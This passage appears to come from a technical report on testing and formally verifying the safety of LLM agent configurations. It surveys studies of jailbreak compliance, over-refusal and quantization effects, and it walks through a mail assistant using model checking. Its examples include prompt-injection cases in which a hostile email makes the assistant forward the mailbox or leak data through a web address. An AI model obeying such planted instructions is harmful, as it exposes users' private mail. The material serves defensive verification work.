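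In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found roughly this pattern in 13 models. They wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing risky requests, asking for clarification or answering directly, and gave the same test requests under each. After accounting for the other factors, the prompt's priority explained 29% of the remaining variance in the criterion and 8% in discriminability. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. More detailed instructions also made models more willing to refuse but did not reliably improve discriminability. The choice of model had a very large effect on both measures.

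The evidence is thinner for the strongest models, since the three frontier models in the study were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. The experiment also covers only refusals in text, without tools. Still, the results give a practical reason to include harmless requests in every comparison of prompts. If P2 blocks more leaks only because the assistant refuses more requests of every kind, the operator will probably soften the prompt after the first complaints and lose the measured safety gain.

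### Variants of the same model

Operators often treat a smaller, cheaper or newer copy of a model as the same model. The most common way to make a model smaller and cheaper to run is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits, a weight can take only sixteen values within the group of weights it is scaled with, and the copy needs about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit original.

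Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their quantized copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, so it was more reluctant overall rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, and Qwen2.5 3B changed in the other direction. The original gave harmful content in 18.0% of cases and the 4-bit copy in 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

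Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect by shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise of equal size. On average, these altered copies behaved like the original. Reversing the real errors reversed the shift, and halving them roughly halved it. The effect therefore depends on the particular errors that a conversion program makes. Another 4-bit format did not shift either model's behaviour. "4-bit" is too coarse an option value in a feature model, so the analyst should list the exact file.

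Quality tests don't reliably show which quantized copies of a model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured text quality and refusals for 51 combinations of model and format. In seven of the eleven copies made with two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In another family of formats, refusals changed by less than 3 points in copies with about five or more bits per weight.

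Averages over models can also hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused an average of 18.6% of safe requests at the original precision and 19.1% at four bits. But one Qwen2.5 model's refusal rate rose by 22.4 points, and another's fell by 15.2. No 8-bit copy changed significantly. All three quantization studies used small models, with at most about seven billion weights in Kadadekar's case, so they can't show how large models respond.

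Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, can do far more damage, even when the examples are harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a Llama 3 model that complied with 75.4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. In a version with additional safety training, compliance rose from 0% to 59.6%. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup led to surprisingly different safety results. Each fine-tuned model therefore needs its own tests, even when two customers fine-tune the same model on similar data or one customer repeats the process.

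Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, found that models distilled to reason better were generally less safe than the original models. In the worst case they highlight, the rate of unsafe answers under one type of attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. A few distilled models, however, resisted some attacks better than the originals had.

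Evidence on how new model releases change safety behaviour is mixed, so one update that changes little is weak evidence about the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product lines on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of violations fell in five lines and rose in four, but the only two changes clearly larger than the noise were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and by 14.9 points for GPT. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave practically the same results on 141 prompts about biological research, but version 4.7 refused 23 more of the prompts without catching any more harmful requests. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite trend for earlier updates, with newer GPT and Claude models refusing substantially less than their predecessors.

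*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) is more optimistic. It found that behaviour was more stable within model families than between them, and suggests that one release can reasonably represent its line. On a test of toxic language, for example, successive Llama models kept harmful answers below 0.12%. This finding is useful for a first guess about an untested release. But an easy test that models almost never fail can't reveal much difference between them, and the agent scenarios in the nine product lines were hard enough to reveal differences of 15 and 23 points.

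A hosted model may also change in the middle of a study. The available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro changed twice during the design of the harmful persuasion test in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025). In two of the most extreme categories, the last version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. Even a fixed version can behave differently depending on how people access it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a model version that refused to rate a pseudo-scientific statement in all fifteen runs through one interface. The same version gave the statement a score of 25 every time through the provider's API.

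### The grader is a setting too

Many safety tests use a second language model as a judge to decide whether each answer is harmful. The judge is not part of the deployed system, but its instructions affect the measured result as strongly as many configuration options do. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to 400 harmful requests. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded them all under twelve differently worded prompts that shared one definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts, although the answers were the same. Most of the variation came from the wording and little from deliberate differences in the grading method. Grades for copyright questions were the most sensitive to the choice of prompt.

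Using one judge prompt for every configuration is necessary but not sufficient, because the effect of the judge's wording depends on the model under test. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across the twelve prompts, but DeepSeek V3 was 10 points worse than GPT-4.1 under one prompt and 32 points worse under another. Models with similar scores could swap ranks. Before merging two configurations, an analyst should therefore check that they score similarly under several judge wordings.

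Zhang had no human labels, so could not determine which wording was most accurate. Kaya labelled a sample of replies by hand and found that 38.3% of those from Qwen2.5 3B were harmful, while the judge model labelled only 21.1% as harmful. Much of the gap came from replies that a length limit had cut off just as they began to comply.

The analyst does not need a judge when the property concerns an action. The harness's log shows whether the mail assistant called S and with which address, and a short program can count those calls the same way for every configuration. The analyst still needs a judge or a human reader to check statements to customers, such as a false promise of a refund.

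### Deciding which configurations to merge

Finding no significant difference between two configurations is not enough to merge them, because a small experiment rarely detects a difference even when there is one. Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs in which the harness blocked forbidden calls with runs in which it didn't, and the rate of attempts differed by at most 4.5 points. But their experiment could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points or more, so a real change of 5 points could easily have gone undetected.

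Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that two configurations differ until the data show otherwise. The analyst first decides how large a difference would be harmless, and merges the two configurations only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within that margin. Kaya used a 90% interval and a margin of 5 points. In the test with the supplied opening words, two of the 4-bit copies passed on the judge's labels, but their intervals on the smaller set of human labels were too wide to decide.

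The margin largely determines how many attempts are needed. Suppose two configurations of the mail assistant both fail in exactly 10% of independent attempts. About 200 attempts on each are just enough to establish equivalence within 5 percentage points, but a margin of 1 point takes nearly 4,900. Using the same test messages for both configurations usually reduces these numbers. The analyst should still compare overall failure rates, not results on individual messages. Kaya's 8-bit copies received a different label on 3% to 10% of prompts, but their overall rates did not shift significantly.

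For the mail assistant, the evidence supports the following decisions.

| Difference between two configurations | Merge? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A is on, but S, W and D are all off | Yes, if A adds nothing to the model's context | The harness code |
| Original weights or an 8-bit copy | Provisionally, after an equivalence test | Small shifts in tests of small models |
| P3 or P4 | Only for models on which both prompts passed the test | Strong interactions between prompt and model |
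| C is on or off, for a property about mail | Only after an equivalence test | C adds a tool description to the context |
| A 4-bit, fine-tuned or distilled copy, or a new release | No, test it separately | Large shifts in either direction |
| M1 or M2 | No | Large differences between models |

Only the first decision is as certain as a proof, because it follows from what the code does. The others hold for the test messages, judge and margin that the analyst used, and changing any other option can invalidate them. If P3 and P4 pass on M1 and M2 but not on M3, the analyst can merge them only for M1 and M2. Those models each have 24 valid combinations of tools and approval, so the merge removes 48 of the 240 configurations, instead of the 60 it would remove if it covered all three models.

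Merging configurations based on their test results works best when failures are common enough to count. If a configuration leaks once in a thousand attempts, three hundred attempts will usually produce no leak, so they would rarely distinguish it from one that leaks a tenth as often. For failures this rare, the analyst needs a bound on the failure rate or a search aimed at the worst configuration.

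## Stating a safety property for a system that contains a neural model

To check a property in all 240 configurations, the analyst must first state it precisely enough that every possible run either satisfies or violates it. For ordinary software, engineers usually start from the program's written requirements. A neural model has no written requirements precise enough for this, so the analyst must either choose a property that doesn't need them or state what the check assumes about the model.

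### Why the model has no specification

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that programmers traditionally write an algorithm when they know one, and use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general rule connecting them. The specification is missing because the developers had no such rule to write down. If they could state exactly which emails are attempts at manipulation, they could have programmed that rule directly.

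The training examples don't replace a specification, because each one fixes the right answer for a single input. Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate this with robustness, the requirement that a small change to the input causes only a small change to the output. For a network f and a given input x̂, it reads

for every x: if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

where ‖·‖ measures distance and ε and δ are small constants. The formula covers infinitely many inputs, nearly all of them absent from the training data, so a network can get every example right and still violate it. Accurate image classifiers do this when a change of a few pixels, too slight for a person to see, alters their answer. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that someone has to write down the required properties even when a system learns from data.

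Engineers have stated formal safety properties for some networks. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a network that receives five measurements of a nearby aircraft and outputs one of five pieces of advice for the pilot. Its engineers wrote nine properties, one of which is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property is easy to formalise because "straight ahead" and "approaching" are ranges of angles and speeds.

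"Harmful" does not correspond to a range of any measurable quantity. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) show that even "pedestrian" has no unambiguous definition. The dictionary's "a person going on foot" leaves out people in wheelchairs, and using "person" instead leaves open how to define a person in an image. They conclude that the training data has to count as part of the specification, although it can also introduce unintended behaviour. Even an agreed definition of "harmful" doesn't settle every case, since the judge in Zhang's experiment gave different verdicts on the same answers when the wording of its prompt changed.

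### The embedding gap

People state requirements about roads, emails and customers, but a network computes with numbers. The embedding converts a real input into those numbers. The embedding gap is the difficulty of connecting a property of the real problem with a property of the numbers.

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, divides the proof into three parts and demonstrates them on a simulated car that a small network steers in a crosswind. The system property is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind changes slowly enough and the position sensor is accurate to within 0.25 metres. A proof about the ordinary code shows that this holds if the controller has a "solution property", which limits how it may steer whenever the last two readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. The embedding, which converts positions into network inputs, rescales the range from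 −4 to 4 metres to the range from 0 to 1, so "within 3.25 metres" becomes 0.09375 ≤ x ≤ 0.90625 in the network property. The Vehicle tool calculates this translation, and an automated prover then checks the network.

This works because the rescaling formula can be reversed. But for text, most vectors of numbers don't correspond to any sentence. Cordeiro and colleagues give a minimal example, in which a field's values "Yes" and "No" become 0.0 and 1.0. A verifier that checks the whole range between them also checks 0.97, which has no meaning. Checking only the two valid values avoids this, but the computation required rises steeply as the number of possible values grows.

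In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied how to verify networks that recognise whether a user is asking "are you a robot?". A proof about such a network covers a region of vectors around a known question. They found that small regions are easier to verify but contain hardly any other real sentences that users will type. Larger regions can include sentences with a different meaning. For example, when a language model rephrased a question about whether the user was chatting to a human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence falls inside the region, the proof guarantees that the network will wrongly treat it as asking whether the system is a robot.

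Casadio and colleagues got better results by building each region from rephrasings of a sentence instead of a fixed distance. Their networks only classify sentences, though. A language model produces text, so to state a property such as "the answer is not harmful", the analyst would have to formalise the outputs as well as the inputs.

### Properties of effects and properties of meaning

Some safety properties concern a system's external effects: which tools it calls, with which arguments and in what order, and where data from one tool ends up. Others concern the meaning of its output, such as whether an answer is harmful or misleading.

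A program can check the harness's log to see whether the mail assistant called the tool S with a certain address, because the log records the tool's name and the address in a fixed format. No program computes exactly whether a reply misled a customer, since that depends on what the customer knew, what the reply implied and how much inaccuracy is acceptable.

Some properties of text are exact, such as "No reply contains a sixteen-digit number", although the assistant could get around this one by writing the digits as words. "The assistant never deletes an important message" concerns an effect, but it is inexact because someone has to decide which messages are important. A useful test is whether the harness can observe everything the property mentions without interpreting it.

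An analyst can sometimes replace a requirement about meaning with a stricter one about effects. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room, then mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. A second language model could screen outgoing emails for private details, but it might not recognise this one as private. Doshi and colleagues instead treat all details of an event as private to its attendees, and block any email that would send those details to anyone else. The harness then has to track only which event the data came from and who is attending. The rule also blocks harmless details unless the user releases them.

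### The mail assistant's property

The property for the mail assistant is that no mail content reaches an outside party unless a person approved that transfer. Three terms in this property need definitions.

- An outside party is any address that is not on the operator's list of internal addresses, and any website.
- A person has approved a transfer only if they confirmed that particular call after seeing its recipient and full contents.
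- Mail content is harder to define, because the model can summarise a message, translate it or hide it in a web address. Everything the model reads can influence everything it writes afterwards. The cautious definition therefore treats every call to an outside party as carrying mail content once the assistant has read any mail.

This definition also covers a search for the weather, so the property forbids some harmless calls, but it misses no leak through S or W. C and D can't leak anything by themselves, since the sandbox has no network access and deleting a message sends nothing.

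Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In this notation, the property is

for every call c: G ( out(c) → O ok(c) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | One tool call; a repeat of a failed call counts as a new one |
| out(c) | The harness is now passing call c, with mail content, to an outside party |
| ok(c) | A person is now approving call c |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true too |
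| O | "Once": at this step or an earlier one |
| G | "Globally": at every step of the run |

In words, a person must approve each call before it goes out. This rule is a safety property because any run that breaks it does so at a definite step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, likewise defines safety properties of agents as temporal formulas over finite sequences of actions.

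Small changes can make the formula useless. If the analyst leaves out c and writes G(out → O ok), a single approval in the morning permits every transfer for the rest of the day. If the analyst replaces O with F ("at this step or a later one"), the approval can come after the mail has gone, and the formula is no longer a safety property.

### Properties that depend on options

Different configurations may need different properties. The law firm's prompt, P1, demands strict confidentiality, so the firm may want a person to approve internal mail as well. Options stay fixed during a run, so the analyst can put a presence condition in front of the formula:

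P1 → for every call c: G ( sent(c) → O ok(c) )

Here sent(c) is true when the harness sends mail to any address, internal or external. The formula constrains only the 60 configurations with P1, not the other 180.

Such conditions can also hide violations. An analyst might restrict the original property to configurations with A, reasoning that the others have no approval step and can't be expected to satisfy it. That would exempt 80 configurations, including the 40 that can send mail without approval. The operator's safety needs should determine the condition, regardless of which configurations can meet them.

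### Three contracts for the model

Whether the property holds depends on both the harness and the model. The analyst can read the harness's code but needs a contract for the model. This contract can be one of three kinds.

The permissive contract allows the model to make any call that the harness allows, in any order and with any arguments. AgentVerify, a tool from Dantas and colleagues, similarly treats the language model as an unpredictable component inside a state machine. A proof under this contract covers every prompt and model variant, and every message an attacker might send. But the contract is pessimistic, so the travel agency's copy fails the property because it has S and W without A, even if its model would never leak anything in practice. The contract also can't be used to prove any property of meaning, because it doesn't restrict what the model writes.

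A measured failure rate applies to a named class of situations. For example, the contract might state that M1 with P2 makes an unapproved outside call in at most 1% of runs when the inbox contains one hostile message from a certain collection. An operator can then accept a configuration that they would have to reject under the permissive contract. But an attacker can write messages unlike those in the collection, and the rate may not hold for another prompt or model.

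A behaviour model learned from runs describes how often the agent moves from one kind of situation to another. It is usually a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current state. Suppose the assistant made an unapproved outside call after 2% of hostile messages in the recorded runs. The chance that it handles 50 such messages in one run without making an unapproved call is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The analyst can calculate this without testing a run with 50 hostile messages.

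The calculation is wrong if earlier messages affect how the model responds to later ones. A model that resists attacks more often after the first one will leak less often than predicted, and one that follows its instructions less reliably in a long context will leak more often. A model learned from recorded runs can also assign zero probability to behaviour that never occurred in them.

Developers also use learned models to monitor agents while they run. According to Dantas and colleagues, ProbGuard uses a Markov chain to predict violations. It gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms in autonomous driving tests, and it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% in household agents. These results show that such models can predict well in a limited setting, but they do not provide a guarantee for new situations.

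| Contract | Assumption about the model | What a successful check establishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None, as long as every call passes through the harness | No run that the harness allows breaks the property | Rejects configurations that might never fail in practice |
| Measured failure rate | New situations resemble the named class | Failures are rare in that class | Repeated runs for each configuration or tested group |
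| Learned behaviour model | The recorded runs are typical and the chosen states capture what matters | An estimated probability of failure, even for untested run lengths | Many detailed logs, and a new model when behaviour changes |

### Combining a contract with a proof

Assume-guarantee reasoning connects the analyst's proof about the harness to the contract's assumptions about the model. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed it for systems that contain neural networks. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues developed a version for networks whose behavior nobody can specify.

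Let H be the harness, N the neural model, K the contract and φ the safety property. The triple ⟨K, H, φ⟩ means that any system that contains H and satisfies K also satisfies φ. The basic rule is

from ⟨K, H, φ⟩ and ⟨true, N, K⟩, conclude ⟨true, H ∥ N, φ⟩

where "true" stands for no assumption and H ∥ N is the harness and the model running together. The analyst first proves that the harness is safe with any model that keeps the contract, and then shows that this model keeps it. Under the permissive contract, every model passes the second step automatically. With a measured rate, the second step is statistical. If the model breaks K in at most 1% of runs in the named class, the system breaks φ in at most 1% of them, because the first step rules out a violation in all the others.

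Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an aircraft that taxis using a network's estimates of its position from camera images. They could not prove anything useful about the network, so they left it out and calculated what the rest of the system needed from it. Their program adds an error state for leaving the taxiway, then works backwards to find every point from which the network can no longer prevent the error. The result is the weakest contract for the network, which rules out only the sequences of estimates that lead to those points. A monitor can enforce this contract while the aircraft is moving, but one that receives only the estimates and not the true position has to block some harmless sequences too.

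The same reasoning applies to a mail assistant with S and W but without A. The weakest contract is that the model makes no outside call after it has read any mail. If the harness enforces this, the property holds for every model, but the assistant can no longer search the web or write to customers. Like the aircraft's monitor, the harness has to block harmless calls because it can't detect whether a call carries mail content.

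A contract may hold in most configurations and fail in one group. Suppose tests support the contract "under P1, the model makes no outside call after reading mail" for M1 and M2, but M3 violates it in 4% of runs. M3 and P1 occur together in twelve configurations. Nine of these don't need the contract, because they either have A or lack both S and W. The proof establishes nothing about the other three, but proofs for the rest of the family remain valid. If the analyst had tested only M1 and assumed the contract everywhere, the report would list those three configurations as safe. The report should therefore state which contract each result relies on and in which configurations that contract was tested.

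### From hazards and policies to rules

So far the property has been given, but in practice someone has to work out which properties matter. Safety engineers have a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it as a chain from losses to hazards, to unsafe control actions, to the constraints that prevent those actions. The paper applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. One hazard is that the tool might email a report before anyone has resolved the errors in it. The paper ties each resulting constraint to a specific place in the code that enforces it.

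For the mail assistant, one loss is that a client's correspondence becomes public. The corresponding hazard is that mail content leaves the company without anyone's consent. One unsafe action is sending a message before a person has approved it. A less obvious one is sending a message whose recipient the model changed after approval. The formula requires approval of the same call c because of this second case.

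Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to agents by asking what each affected person values and turning those values into possible losses. They then derive requirements and translate them into rules on data flows and tool sequences. In the calendar example, other attendees value timely news, so the agent must email every attendee directly after each change to an event.

Doshi and colleagues' rules can block a sequence of calls, require it, allow it automatically or ask the user to confirm it. The harness needs reliable labels to apply these rules, covering what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of the calendar agent with Alloy, a tool that searches all runs up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found leaks of private data when the rules were absent but found none when they were applied, and the agent could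 still reschedule and notify people safely. This shows that the rules work in the model if the labels are correct.

Many companies already have written policies, and *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that turns them into rules for tool calls. A language model reads each clause and proposes rules using a fixed list of conditions. Each rule blocks a call either while a condition holds or until it holds. Ordinary code checks the proposed rules and later applies them to every call. This code takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user has agreed.

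Yu and colleagues tested the rules in simulated customer service, using an agent built on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. The violation rate among calls that changed data fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop. They measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, since checking against the compiled rules would miss anything those rules left out.

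### When the translation is wrong

Yu and colleagues found structural faults in 29 of 79 unchecked candidate rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the shop (13%). One shop rule blocked every tool until the customer had proved their identity, including the two tools that establish identity, so no tool could ever have run. Without the automatic checks, most of the final rules in both domains could not have worked. A stronger language model made some of the same mistakes.

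A rule can also work exactly as written and still express the wrong policy. The airline's policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but it lets these passengers change cabin. Both the compiled rule and the handwritten rule wrongly blocked cabin changes. Another rule was too weak. The policy allowed the agent to create only calendar events that the user had requested, but the rule checked only whether the user had requested some change. An attacker's event got through because the user had asked for an email.

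Dantas and colleagues report a similar pattern when models translate ordinary language into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's output was well formed in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%, and the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Those models are old and planning problems are not safety rules, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the gap shows why correct syntax is poor evidence of correct meaning. If a formula omits the dangerous case, a model checker can report that an unsafe system has no violations.

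Elboher, Peleg and colleagues found in *Talking with Verifiers* (2026) that errors can also arise when a tool connects words to data. Their system translates requests such as "the bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded" into formal queries about an image classifier. Language models identified the object and the operation correctly in 85% to 100% of cases, but the best single setting located the object in the image only 55% of the time. The design therefore has the user confirm the location before verification starts.

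Several checks catch different errors:

- Static checks find rules that can never work, such as the one that blocked identification.
- A majority vote over repeated translations removes unstable results. Yu and colleagues used five, but a vote can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.
- Replaying old conversations shows which legitimate calls a rule would have refused. In a telephone company's policy, this exposed a rule that blocked payment requests exactly when a bill was overdue. It would have refused 47 of 49 such calls in successful conversations.
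- An independent set of rules can reveal missing clauses. When Yu and colleagues audited theirs, they found two gaps, and filling them raised the shop's measured violation rate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

For a single formula like the mail assistant's, the analyst can write a dozen short runs by hand and decide in advance which ones should fail. A run with one approval and two outgoing messages exposes the version without c. A run in which the approval comes after the message exposes the version with F. Someone who did not write the formula should choose the runs, because the same misunderstanding could otherwise affect both.

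### Harm that involves no tool call

One objection to properties of tool calls is that they miss much of the harm a language model can do. The mail assistant could satisfy its property in every run and still give dangerous advice or misstate a deadline. In the travel tests by Yu and colleagues, four of the five attacks that succeeded against the compiled rules required the agent only to recommend a particular place to the user, so there was no tool call to block. Approval also depends on people, who may trust a false summary or, as Doshi and colleagues warn, stop reading confirmation requests when there are too many.

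Rules on calls can also make an agent less useful. On tasks in the messaging service Slack, the compiled rules stopped every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3%. The agent often had to write to people or open links it had found by reading, and the rules allowed only those the user had named. A mail assistant does much the same work, so an operator should expect a rule of this kind to keep it from completing many ordinary tasks.

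An exact property protects against the actions that are hardest to undo, and under the permissive contract that protection doesn't depend on the model behaving well. The property also covers some harmful text, since a false promise to an outside customer has to pass through S, where a person can read it first. It doesn't cover text that the assistant shows directly to its user, so the operator needs measured failure rates for that text. For an assistant that mainly gives medical or legal advice, those measurements would be the more important part of the safety case.

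## Checking all configurations in one pass with model checking

Under the permissive contract, the mail assistant's safety property depends only on the harness, and a model checker can determine in one search which of the 240 configurations satisfy it. The analyst describes all the configurations as a single state machine and marks each step with the options it requires. The search then returns a formula describing the configurations in which mail content can get out without approval.

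### A state machine with presence conditions

A transition system describes a single program by its states and the steps between them. Formally, it is a tuple (Q, Act, T, I), where

- Q is a finite set of states,
- Act is a set of actions,
- T ⊆ Q × Act × Q is the set of transitions, so that (q, a, q′) means that action a can take the system from q to q′, and
- I ⊆ Q is the set of starting states.

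A run begins in a starting state and follows transitions. Most definitions also label each state with the facts that hold there, so that a temporal formula can refer to them.

A featured transition system adds the feature model F, written as a formula, and a function γ that gives each transition t a presence condition γ(t). Fixing a configuration k turns this machine into an ordinary transition system, called the projection to k. It has the same states but only the transitions whose presence conditions k satisfies:

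Tₖ = { t ∈ T : k ⊨ γ(t) }

The family satisfies a property if the projection to every valid configuration does.

In the original version by Classen and colleagues, each transition carried a single feature, and a priority order let one feature override another. In their vending machine, for example, the step "free" overrides the step "pay". Boolean presence conditions make the priorities unnecessary: *On Featured Transition Systems* (Legay, Perrouin and colleagues, 2017) gives the payment step the condition "not free drinks".

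The mail assistant has five states. In Start, it has not read any mail. In Read, it has read some and no outside call is pending. In Waiting, the harness is holding an outside call for approval, and in Approved, a person has confirmed that call. In Leak, the bad state, an outside call has gone out without approval. The harness handles one call at a time.

| From | Step | To | Presence condition |
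|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The assistant reads mail | Read | true |
| Read | The assistant reads more mail | Read | true |
| Read | The assistant runs code | Read | C |
| Read | The assistant deletes mail after approval | Read | D |
| Read | The harness holds a message to an outside address | Waiting | S ∧ A |
| Read | The harness holds a web call | Waiting | W ∧ A |
| Waiting | A person refuses the call | Read | A |
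| Waiting | A person approves the call | Approved | A |
| Approved | The harness passes the call | Read | true |
| Read | The harness passes a message to an outside address at once | Leak | S ∧ ¬A |
| Read | The harness passes a web call at once | Leak | W ∧ ¬A |

The table omits internal mail and outside calls made before the assistant has read anything, because neither can break the property. It also has no row for what the model decides, because the permissive contract lets the model attempt any call.

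The law firm's copy has no optional tools and no approval step. The projection to it keeps three of the eleven transitions and can only read mail. The projection to the travel agency's copy keeps those three and both transitions to Leak.

### The search

For every state q, the search keeps a formula R(q) that describes the configurations known to reach q.

1. Set R(q) to F for each starting state and to "false" for all other states. Put the starting states on a to-do list.
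2. Take a state q off the list. For each transition t from q to some state q′, form R(q) ∧ γ(t). This formula describes the configurations that can reach q and then take t.
3. Ask a SAT solver whether R(q) ∧ γ(t) ∧ ¬R(q′) is satisfiable. If it is, some configuration has reached q′ for the first time. Replace R(q′) with R(q′) ∨ (R(q) ∧ γ(t)) and put q′ on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty. The violating configurations are those in the formulas of the bad states.

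Starting from F keeps invalid configurations out of the result.

The search has to stop, because every update adds at least one configuration to some state's formula. Five states and 240 configurations allow at most 1,200 updates.

When the search stops, each formula R(q) describes exactly the configurations that can reach state q in the given state machine. The search adds a configuration to a formula only if the configuration has a transition to that state from one it can already reach, so there are no false alarms. To see that the search misses nothing, suppose that configuration k has a run q₀, q₁, …, qₙ. The formula R(q₀) contains k from the start. Whenever k enters R(qᵢ), the search puts qᵢ on the list. When the search later processes qᵢ, it adds k to R(qᵢ₊₁) because k satisfies the presence condition of the next transition. By induction, k is in R(qₙ) when the search stops.

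Carrying the formula along the whole path also prevents the search from combining steps of different configurations. Classen and colleagues point out that a search that ignored the features would find a vending machine that charges one customer and gives the next a free drink, although no machine in the family does this. In the mail assistant, a run that waits for approval of one message and sends the next at once would collect the condition A ∧ ¬A, which no configuration satisfies. (If the approval window has a "don't ask again" button, such a run is possible, and the analyst has to record the current approval setting in the state.)

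### Which configurations can leak

The search begins with all 240 configurations in Start. Reading mail requires no option, so all 240 also reach Read. From there, configurations with A and at least one of S and W go to Waiting, and then to Approved. Configurations satisfying S ∧ ¬A reach Leak through the message step, and the web step extends this set to (S ∧ ¬A) ∨ (W ∧ ¬A). The steps back to Read add no configurations because all 240 are already there, so the search stops.

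| State | Configurations that reach it, within F | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all | 240 |
| Read | all | 240 |
| Waiting | A ∧ (S ∨ W) | 120 |
| Approved | A ∧ (S ∨ W) | 120 |
| Leak | ¬A ∧ (S ∨ W) | 60 |

A leak is therefore possible exactly when A is off and S or W is on. D requires A, so D is off in all of these configurations. There are five valid combinations of model and C, four prompts, and three combinations of S and W with at least one of them on, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 configurations. The other 180 are safe because 160 have the approval step and 20 have neither the approval step nor a tool that can send anything out.

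A counterexample shows how the violation happens. In the shortest one that uses S, the assistant reads a message containing an instruction to forward the mailbox, the model calls S with an outside address, and the harness lets the call through. The presence condition of this run is S ∧ ¬A, which holds in 40 configurations, including the travel agency's copy. A similar run puts the contents of a message into a web address. Its condition, W ∧ ¬A, also holds in 40 configurations, 20 of which also have S.

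Checking the configurations one by one would take 240 searches that visit 780 states in total. The family-based search processes five states and makes eleven solver calls, one for each transition. A solver call takes longer than an ordinary step, so the search time falls by a smaller factor than the number of states. The family-based search saves work by examining behaviour shared by every configuration, such as reading mail, only once.

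The same method can check a property for part of the family by starting from a narrower formula. The law firm's stricter property also requires approval of internal mail, but only under P1. The analyst adds a step for unapproved internal mail and starts the search from F ∧ P1. The search finds violations in 10 of the 60 configurations with P1, those where A is off and S is on.

In this example, the states already record everything needed to check the property, such as whether a person has approved the call. In general, a tool translates the negation of a temporal formula into a small automaton that follows each run and reaches an accepting state when the run breaks the property. The tool then searches pairs of system and automaton states. To show that a property such as "every customer eventually gets a reply" fails, the tool has to find a cycle that the system can repeat forever without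 replying, rather than a single bad state, and this requires a second search.

### Why the result covers future models

The condition ¬A ∧ (S ∨ W) does not depend on the model or the prompt, because the state machine includes every call that the harness allows. A real model makes only some of these calls, so each of its runs corresponds to a run of the machine. If no run of the machine reaches Leak, no run with the real model does either. The 180 safe configurations therefore stay safe if an operator rewrites the prompt or replaces M1 with a future model.

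If the vendor adds a model M4 that can use every tool, the family grows by 96 configurations. The formula shows without a new search that 24 of them can leak and 72 cannot. For those 24, the result means only that the harness would not stop a leak. Testing is needed to find out whether M4 would ever cause one.

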